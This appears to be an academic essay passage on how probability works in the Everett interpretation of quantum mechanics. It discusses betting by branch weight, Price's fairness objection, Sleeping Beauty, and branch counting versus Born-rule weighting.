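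The basic tools are general probabilities, such as the probability that a fair coin lands heads or that a person with a certain gene develops cancer. Casinos and insurers use these probabilities, which would exist even if the world were deterministic. People learn them partly from stable frequencies, but they are not simply frequencies. A theory is also needed to group cases, for instance by explaining which physical features make a die fair. Someone who knows only an event's type can use the general probability for that type as their credence.

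Alice has such probabilities before she measures anything. Ismael had already noted this in *Replies to Peter Lewis*, where she called them indefinite. On her 2005 view, they became useful after branching, when an observer could ask about the result in her own branch. Her 2015 view uses them to guide action before branching.

Bacciagaluppi and Ismael explain this by imagining a gambler in a universe without branching who will play roulette indefinitely and is certain that every result will come up. The gambler must choose one strategy now and stick to it. A person who walks into a casino in an Everett universe is in a similar position, because they are choosing a policy for a universe in which every result occurs. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael argue that if practical reasons justify betting by the general probabilities in one case, they also do so in the other.

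Alice's single bet differs from a long series of bets because her "up" successor can't send any money to the successor who lost. A gambler who buys the bet 1,000 times can make up for losses with wins. They pay $6,000, can expect about 800 wins, and so make about $2,000, which makes the comparison attractive.

Repeating the bet in an Everett universe helps only if one already cares about weight. If Alice buys the bet on each of ten electrons, she profits in every sequence with at least seven "ups". Those sequences have a combined weight of about 0.88, but they are only 176 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so she makes no profit in most sequences.

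Bacciagaluppi and Ismael support going by branch weight on both empirical and mathematical grounds. Recorded frequencies fit the Born rule, and Gleason's theorem singles out the rule under fairly natural conditions. Everett also argued for it from consistency over time. Suppose there is one "up" branch of weight 0.8 and one "down" branch of weight 0.2. If the "up" branch splits into four branches of weight 0.2 each, the total weight of "up" is still 0.8. Counting branches instead would raise the share of "up" from one half to four fifths, although nobody's result has changed. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael note that the Deutsch–Wallace proof depends on the same kind of consistency. They think the proof can make the Born rule more natural but doesn't show that everyone who departs from it is irrational.

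### The successor who loses

Price challenges the idea that Alice's decision resembles ordinary betting. In a universe with one outcome, people give little importance to an unlikely victim because they are confident no such victim will exist. In an Everett universe, the victim certainly exists, and a low branch weight doesn't make the victim's pain less real. Price asks why a low weight should then make the victim matter less.

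Price illustrates the point with a swimmer who loses a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy the remaining leg and attach the copy, and the swimmer accepts the small risk of the operation. But the clinic actually copies the whole person and takes the good leg from the copy, who wakes up in another ward with no legs. Most people would be less willing to accept this, and Price says it doesn't seem any better when they learn that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

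The example suggests that Alice's choice is partly about fairness. Someone might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level, whatever the others gain. They could also reject the usual axiom of decision theory that an option is better if it makes some outcomes better and none worse. Price imagines a parent who can leave seven children $1,000 each, or leave six $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. Many parents would choose the equal shares.

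Greaves answers that all of Alice's successors are Alice, so her choice is more like one person's gamble than like dividing money among children. Price replies that in decision theory it has never mattered who receives the benefits, only how much the person choosing values them. Maximising a weighted sum is itself a preference about the whole branching universe, and rationality doesn't require any particular preferences.

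This is a strong objection to Wallace's claim that everyone is rationally required to use the Born rule. It is weaker against Bacciagaluppi and Ismael, who can agree that Alice is not irrational to insist on fairness. But they still need to explain why a policy that suits one gambler over many rounds should suit many successors who each play once. The disagreement is sharper because Price is himself a pragmatist about probability. He compares probabilities to a map that people use when they must act without knowing something that matters, and he asks what Alice would need such a map for. The best answer is probably that she needs a way to trade one successor's interests against another's, which is a real practical need but different from the one probabilities serve in a casino.

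### Does the proof assume what it proves?

Price argued in an earlier paper, *Probability in the Everett World*, that the proof is circular. He imagines a "Heretic" who knows that two branches have equal weight but chooses as if their weights were one third and two thirds. The Heretic prefers the game that pays in the favoured branch, even knowing that both games lead to the same state after erasure. Price concludes that the proof rules out the Heretic only by assuming that the actual weights should guide choice.

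Price adds that if Alice must be indifferent whenever the final state is the same, she should also be indifferent between winning and losing, since both belong to the same final state. This second argument fails because indifference between two wholes doesn't require indifference between their parts. One can be indifferent between two identical cakes and still prefer the slice with the cherry. The Heretic's position is harder to dismiss, but it is strange. After erasure, both games leave the same people with the same money in branches of the same weight, so the Heretic's preference between them can concern only a record that no longer exists. The proof assumes that this record shouldn't matter, but that assumption is easier to accept than branching indifference.

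Other critics find a circularity earlier, in the use of branches. Decoherence never removes interference completely. It leaves terms with very small amplitudes, which physicists ignore. Normally they can justify this by saying that a very small amplitude means a very small probability. Steeger and Read report that David Baker, Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault question whether Everettians can ignore such terms before connecting amplitudes with probability. If they cannot, the proof is circular, because it derives probability from branches that it needs probability to obtain.

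Steeger and Read answer that Everettians need only part of the Born rule to identify branches. They must assume that a weight very close to 0 means a chance very close to 0, but not what a weight of 0.8 or 0.2 means. They can then use symmetry to get the values in between. Steeger and Read accept that this doesn't explain what chance is in an Everett universe. It determines the values of chances for someone who already has a use for the concept.

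The answer avoids the circularity, but the assumption is stronger than it looks. In a long series of measurements, the many sequences with about half "ups" together have almost no weight, so anyone who treats a negligible weight as a negligible chance has already rejected branch counting for long series before the proof begins.

Bacciagaluppi and Ismael may also need to assume that small weights are negligible. They take the separate histories as given and introduce probability only as a tool for the people inside them. But if finding those histories requires that assumption, probability enters their account sooner than they say. Their advice to Alice could stay the same, since they never promised to derive the Born rule from premises that don't involve probability.

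## What to believe after branching: evidence, Sleeping Beauty and branch counting

Advice about betting is useful to Alice only if she has reason to believe the Everett interpretation. Physicists believe quantum mechanics largely because its probabilities match the results of experiments, and Lewis doubted that an Everettian can appeal to this evidence. He held that results can confirm a theory only if people can assign them probabilities before the measurement, but on Ismael's 2005 view, Alice cannot yet ask about the result in her own branch. The theory would then be empirically incoherent, meaning that it might be true, but if it were, nobody could have good evidence for it.

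### Evidence about events that have already happened

In *Replies to Peter Lewis*, Ismael says she doesn't understand where this requirement comes from. Evolution, continental drift and the early universe involve events long past, and scientists still find evidence for theories about them. In her view, a theory makes predictions if it has consequences that we can check by observation, and the fit between theory and evidence doesn't depend on which came first.

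Ismael seems right that we need to assign evidence a probability before we see it, but not before it exists. A geologist who expects to find the same fossils in Brazil and West Africa is predicting the outcome of a dig, even though the animals died millions of years ago. Alice can likewise assign a probability to her result after branching if she keeps her eyes shut. *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse* (Tappenden 2009) gives the interval between branching and looking an essential role in confirmation, while allowing that uncertainty before the measurement may not matter.

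Suppose that Alice has two theories about her apparatus and gives each a credence of 0.5. The first gives "up" a weight of 0.8 and the second gives it a weight of 0.5. If she can treat these weights as probabilities for what she will find, Bayes's theorem gives her new credence in the first theory when she sees "up":

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

After eight "ups" in ten measurements it would be about 0.87. But suppose each theory implies only that both results occur. Then "up" is certain to occur somewhere on either theory, so Alice's credence stays at 0.5 however many electrons she measures. To learn anything, she has to treat "up occurs *here*" as her evidence and give it a probability that depends on the weights.

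Ismael's retrospective probabilities do apply to the result here. She adds that frequencies far from those the Born rule predicts would count against the Everett interpretation as surely as against a collapse theory, because they occur only in a vanishingly small set of branches. But that set is small in total weight, not in number of branches. Her reply to Lewis therefore addresses the timing of predictions but leaves open why Alice should use 0.8, and she lists justifying the Born measure among the serious remaining problems.

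Greaves tries to get the same result from the caring measure, without any uncertainty about branches. She adapts a standard argument in which a bookmaker exploits people who don't update by Bayes's theorem. Suppose Alice plans to raise her credence in the first theory to 0.7 on seeing "up", instead of 0.62. Before the measurement, the bookmaker pays her $61.54 for a ticket that obliges her to pay $100 if the first theory is true. The sale is cancelled if she sees "down". The bookmaker also sells her a bet that costs $5.50 and pays $8.46 on "up". If she sees "up", she buys an identical ticket from the bookmaker for $70. The two tickets then cancel out and leave her $8.46 poorer, which the bet repays. Each price looks fair to Alice when she accepts it, but both of her successors end up $5.50 worse off. Greaves argues that losing money in every branch is as bad as losing money whatever happens,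 because the people in those branches are Alice's whole future.

Greaves admits that this argument does not work against someone who regards the result as irrelevant to the theories and leaves her credence at 0.5. Such a person would value the ticket at $50 both before and after seeing "up", so the bookmaker could not exploit a change in price. To persuade her to change her credence, one would have to explain why a theory on which she should care more about her "up" successor gains support when that successor sees "up". A parent who cares more about one child than another has no reason to treat what that child sees as better evidence. Greaves still defends her account on the grounds that nobody has another explanation of how evidence could confirm a branching theory, and that it would be suspicious if no evidence could.

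Uncertainty after branching is such an account, and a more natural one, because Alice learns something when she opens her eyes. But it works only if her credences match the branch weights while her eyes are shut. If she gives each of the two branches one half whatever their weights, seeing "up" is equally likely on both theories and supports neither.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers often test rules for self-locating credence on a puzzle that Adam Elga introduced to the field in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

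In *A thirder and an Everettian*, Papineau and Durà-Vilà set out the main argument on each side. "Halfers" say that Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing new, since she knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" argue that if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so only a third of wakings would follow heads. Papineau and Durà-Vilà report that the overwhelming majority of philosophers are thirders.

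Ismael thinks the puzzle contains two questions with different answers. The chance that the coin lands heads is 1/2, while the general probability that a waking after the toss follows heads is 1/3 in Elga's version. Beauty can know both numbers on Sunday. When she wakes, she can refer to *this* waking, and the general probability becomes the probability that this waking followed heads. Ismael is therefore a thirder about Beauty's credence, although she doesn't use the word. She also thinks Beauty doesn't need to revise her expectations about particular days. If Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would go to a concert on Tuesday, she is still sure of it when she wakes, but she doesn't know whether the concert is today.

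According to Ismael, the Everett case works the same way, except that the chance and the general probability are equal. The chance of "up" is 0.8, and so is the general probability that an observer after the measurement is in an "up" branch.

That is true only if one weights the branches. Thirders get 1/3 by counting each waking equally. If Ismael counted Alice's two successors in the same way, the general probability of "up" would be 1/2 while the chance remained 0.8, so the two would differ, as they do for Beauty. The difference would not appear if the branches had equal weights. Ismael defines a general probability as the value that relative frequencies approach in large *typical* ensembles, but this doesn't remove the need for weights, because ensembles that are typical by weight are not typical by number. Her claim is consistent if one counts wakings within a branch and weights observers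 in different branches, but the claim can't be a reason for weighting those observers.

### Must an Everettian answer one half?

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, Lewis (2006) argued that an Everettian can't be a thirder. He starts with a version without a coin, in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days and erase her memory in between. Beauty on Sunday has two later selves who don't share their new memories, and each is unsure which she is. Alice is in the same position if she measures an electron whose two outcomes have equal weight and keeps her eyes shut.

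Lewis then asks what Alice and Beauty should each think beforehand. Everettians want Alice to give "I will see up" a probability of 1/2, though she knows that one of her successors will see it. Beauty, by contrast, seems certain that she will wake on Monday and that she will wake on Tuesday. If Alice should think like Beauty, she gives each result a probability of 1, and Everettians can't recover the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. If Beauty should think like Alice, she treats the two wakings as though a second coin decided which one she will have. In the full puzzle, she then expects exactly one waking whichever way the first coin lands. The probabilities are 1/2 for heads and Monday, 1/4 for tails and Monday, and 1/4 for tails and Tuesday, so her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2.

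Ismael can accept the parallel and still be a thirder. She concedes that Alice is certain beforehand that both results will occur, and she gives Alice and Beauty the same substitute for uncertainty, a general probability. Lewis would reply that any account of Everettian probability must make people behave as if they were uncertain, so Beauty should bet on heads at even odds. But the two cases also differ in how bets pay out. If Beauty stakes $1 on heads at even odds every time she wakes, she wins $1 after heads and loses $2 after tails, because she pays for both losing bets, whereas each of Alice's successors bets with her own money. Peterson (2009), in *Qeauty and the Books*, also uses betting arguments to separate the two cases.

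Papineau and Durà-Vilà rejected the parallel itself. If the coin lands tails, both of Beauty's wakings are in one branch, whereas Alice's two results are in different branches. Everettians assign probabilities below 1 only where reality branches, so they can agree that after tails Beauty is certain to wake on both days, and still answer 1/3 as others do. Vaidman's account might support Lewis, since it derives Alice's probabilities from her successors' ignorance, and Beauty's later selves are ignorant too. Papineau and Durà-Vilà say this would be a problem for Vaidman's account, not for Everettians in general.

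Lewis (2008), in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà*, defended his argument by pointing out that the underlying physics contains no branching either, since branches emerge only on a large scale through decoherence. He also argued that even a real metaphysical difference shouldn't matter when the two situations are alike in what each person knows. Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *Reply to Lewis*, answered that metaphysics matters to credence all the time. People should match their credences to the objective chances (the Principal Principle), and those chances depend on what the world is like. For an Everettian, the chances are branch weights.

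This answer defends the consistency of their position, but it assumes that branch weights are chances that should guide belief, which critics of the Everett interpretation dispute. Lewis later moved to an unusual compromise in *Credence and self-location* (2010), giving "heads" a credence of 1/2 but "heads, and it is Monday" a credence of 1/3, even though Beauty is awake after heads only on a Monday.

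In *Confirmation in a Branching World*, Bradley (2010) agreed with Lewis that Everettians must be halfers and thought this was good news for them. He worried that evidence for many worlds might be too easy to get. Suppose Alice gives probability 1/2 to the Everett interpretation and 1/2 to a theory on which only one result occurs. If her evidence is that "up" occurs somewhere, that was certain on the first theory and had probability 1/2 on the second, so her credence in many worlds rises to 2/3. Seeing "down" would have raised it by the same amount. After ten measurements the odds would be 1,024 to 1. Bradley remarks that, by this reasoning, the ancients could have found overwhelming evidence for many worlds by looking at the weather.

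Bradley's solution takes into account how people get their evidence. Suppose an urn contains a big ball and a small ball if a coin landed tails, but only one ball, equally likely to be either size, if it landed heads. Someone shakes a small ball out through a hole in the urn. If the hole is too narrow for big balls, this result was certain after tails and supports tails. If the hole is wide enough that either ball could have come out, the result had a probability of 1/2 either way and supports neither. Alice's situation is like the wide-hole case. She learns that "up" occurs in *her* branch, which had a probability of 1/2 on both theories if the weights are equal. Bradley applies the same reasoning to Beauty and concludes that she should not treat merely being awake as support for tails.

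Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, accepted this account of Alice's evidence but not the conclusion about Beauty. The cases differ because chance determines how Beauty's coin lands but not whether the Everett interpretation is true. Wilson therefore relied on Elga's argument from chance. The researchers can toss the coin on Monday night without changing the puzzle. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the toss is still to come, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. If she learns that it is Tuesday, her credence should be 0. Since she can't rule out Tuesday when she wakes, her credence must then be below 1/2.

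Bradley (2014) replied, in a paper also called *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, that learning it is Monday is evidence for heads, because learning it was Tuesday would have proved tails. On the usual halfer figures, Beauty should then give heads a credence of 2/3 before anyone has tossed the coin. Bradley admits that this is odd, but his other objection is more persuasive. Suppose the number of wakings depends instead on whether an even number of stars will be visible on Monday night, and Beauty gives that a credence of 1/2. No chance process need be involved, yet it would be strange to answer 1/3 for the coin and 1/2 for the stars. Thirders therefore need something better than chance to explain why extra wakings support tails but extra branches don't support the Everett interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, still defends the halfer answer,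 whether there is one world or many.

### Weight or number

The kind of credence Alice has with her eyes shut applies to far more than laboratory results. Wallace thinks that almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are probably beliefs about where we are in a branching reality.

Sebens and Carroll derive the Born rule for such beliefs from what they call the Epistemic Separability Principle. Roughly, it says that Alice's credence about a result should not depend on what happens elsewhere in her environment. To see how it works, suppose that a machine in another room links Alice's electron to a red or a blue card, and compare two ways of doing so:

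√0.5 |up, red⟩ + √0.5 |down, blue⟩

√0.5 |up, blue⟩ + √0.5 |down, red⟩

Only the cards have changed, so Alice's credence in "up" should be the same in both cases. By the same principle, her credence in "red" should also be the same in both, since relative to the card only the electron has changed. But "red" goes with "up" in the first case and with "down" in the second. Her credence in "up" must therefore equal her credence in "down", so each is 1/2. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, something in the environment can divide the "up" branch into four equal parts, as in Deutsch's proof, and the principle then gives a credence of 4/5 in "up".

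The principle looks modest because it seems absurd for Alice to change her mind about her electron when someone measures a particle on Mars. A branch counter will answer that the measurement creates more Alices as well as changing her surroundings, and that the number of Alices might matter. Sebens and Carroll have to assume that splitting a branch doesn't add observers the way copying Alice within a branch would.

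This distinction lets an Everettian be a thirder. According to *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014), an observer's credence in being at a given place should equal the weight of the branch there divided by the total weight for all the places they might be. Suppose a quantum measurement with equal weights replaces Beauty's coin. Her three possible wakings each have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 3/2, so heads gets 1/3. Alice's successors have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1, so "up" gets 0.8. The same totals could be used to answer Bradley. Tails adds a second waking without reducing the weight of the first, whereas branching only divides a weight of 1 among more people, so an extra branch gives no extra support to many worlds. This explanation is better than Wilson's, but only someone who already accepts that weights matter can use it.

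Khawaja does not accept it. Simple branch counting is open to Everett's objection about consistency over time. Khawaja's rule, Indexed Branch-Counting, avoids this objection by counting branches only when Alice looks. Suppose she measures an electron, and a second measurement takes place only if the result was "up". If she looks after the first measurement, when half the branches are "up" branches, her credence in "up" should be 1/2. If she waits to look until after the second, when two thirds of the branches are "up" branches, her credence should be 2/3.

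Khawaja defends the rule by asking which credence would make Alice's successors most accurate. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If both successors have a credence of 0.8 in "up", the "up" successor's penalty is 0.04 and the other's is 0.64, a total of 0.68. With a credence of 0.5 they each get 0.25, and the total of 0.5 is the lowest possible. But multiplying each penalty by the weight of its branch gives totals of 0.16 for a credence of 0.8 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, which makes 0.8 the best choice. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether Alice should count her successors equally or by weight. Khawaja recognises this and argues, much as Price does about pain, that she should count them equally because a low weight doesn't make anyone's beliefs less mistaken.

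A second argument uses exchangeability, which requires one to be indifferent between arrangements that differ only in order. All the ways of distributing observers among the branches contain the same number who see "up", so Khawaja thinks Alice should give each arrangement the same credence. However, moving Alice to another branch also changes her branch's weight, so the arrangements are alike in every relevant respect only if weight is irrelevant.

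Khawaja answers the objection that there is no definite number of branches by pointing out that objective chances may be vague too, and nobody concludes that people should ignore them. Alice could have a vague credence that covers the range of acceptable counts. This is a fair reply to the claim that counting makes no sense, but how useful the rule is depends on how wide the range is. If the share of "up" branches could be anything from a tenth to nine tenths, depending on how the branches were divided, Alice would learn very little from counting.

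Saunders has tried to reconcile the two sides by counting only branches of equal amplitude, which gives the Born rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) calls this a step in the right direction but not enough to derive the rule. Khawaja objects that decoherence already determines, at least roughly, what a branch is, and doesn't divide the universe into equal amounts. Saunders had already objected to ordinary counting because the proportion of "down" branches stays the same as the weight of "down" shrinks towards zero, then suddenly drops to zero. Khawaja grants this but sees no reason why a rule for belief must vary smoothly with the quantum state.

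If Khawaja is right, that is a problem for the Everett interpretation rather than a reason for physicists to start counting branches. Their records fit the Born rule, but if the interpretation were true, they should have expected something else. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael cite those records in support of going by weight, but a critic can accept that the Born rule works and take its success as evidence that we don't live in an Everett universe.

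### Does Alice have anything to be uncertain about?

Other critics doubt that any rule could be correct here. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that probabilities require a selection process, and that there is none when every branch occurs. Bradley's comparison with an urn faces the same objection, since no process picks Alice from a collection of observers. Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which world is actual from "pure" self-locating uncertainty, in which all the possible locations belong to the same world. As Gao summarises Adlam's view, physical facts place no rational constraint on credences of the pure kind. If so, Alice may follow the Born rule while her eyes are shut, but she would be no less rational if she counted branches instead.

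The physicist Adrian Kent questions whether self-locating uncertainty makes sense at all in the universal quantum state. According to Gao, Kent objects that it confuses two points of view. A complete description of the state from outside includes one observer who sees "up" and another who sees "down". The question "Which one am I?" arises only from inside, and the physics contains no further fact that would answer it. Ismael can agree that the physics isn't missing such a fact, just as a walker's map can be complete even though she can't tell which valley she is in.

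If Gao is right that no observer can have self-locating uncertainty, derivations like Sebens and Carroll's fail because they assume it, though decision-theoretic ones might still succeed. One might answer that the part of Alice that stores the result and the part that forms beliefs together make up one uncertain observer. Gao replies that if the two parts interact, the record reaches her beliefs, and if they don't, they aren't a single thinker. But a single thinker can store something that doesn't reach her beliefs for a while, as when she fails to recall a name that comes back to her an hour later. Gao objects that a forgotten name, unlike a record of the result, doesn't determine which branch someone is in. In Vaidman's two-room experiment, however, the sleeper's position determines her branch without any such record.

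Gao also rejects the comparison with Sleeping Beauty, arguing that her possible days are not both actual. But if the coin lands tails, both days are actual, because the researchers wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and each time she can wonder which day it is. Beauty is a good example of someone uncertain about her location within a single world.

Ismael's account of surprise would hold even if Gao were right. An observer who learns the result at the moment of branching can still ask how probable it was given the past she shares with the others. The only difference is that she would never have a period in which her credence was 0.8, so the simplest explanation of how seeing "up" could be evidence for anything would not apply.
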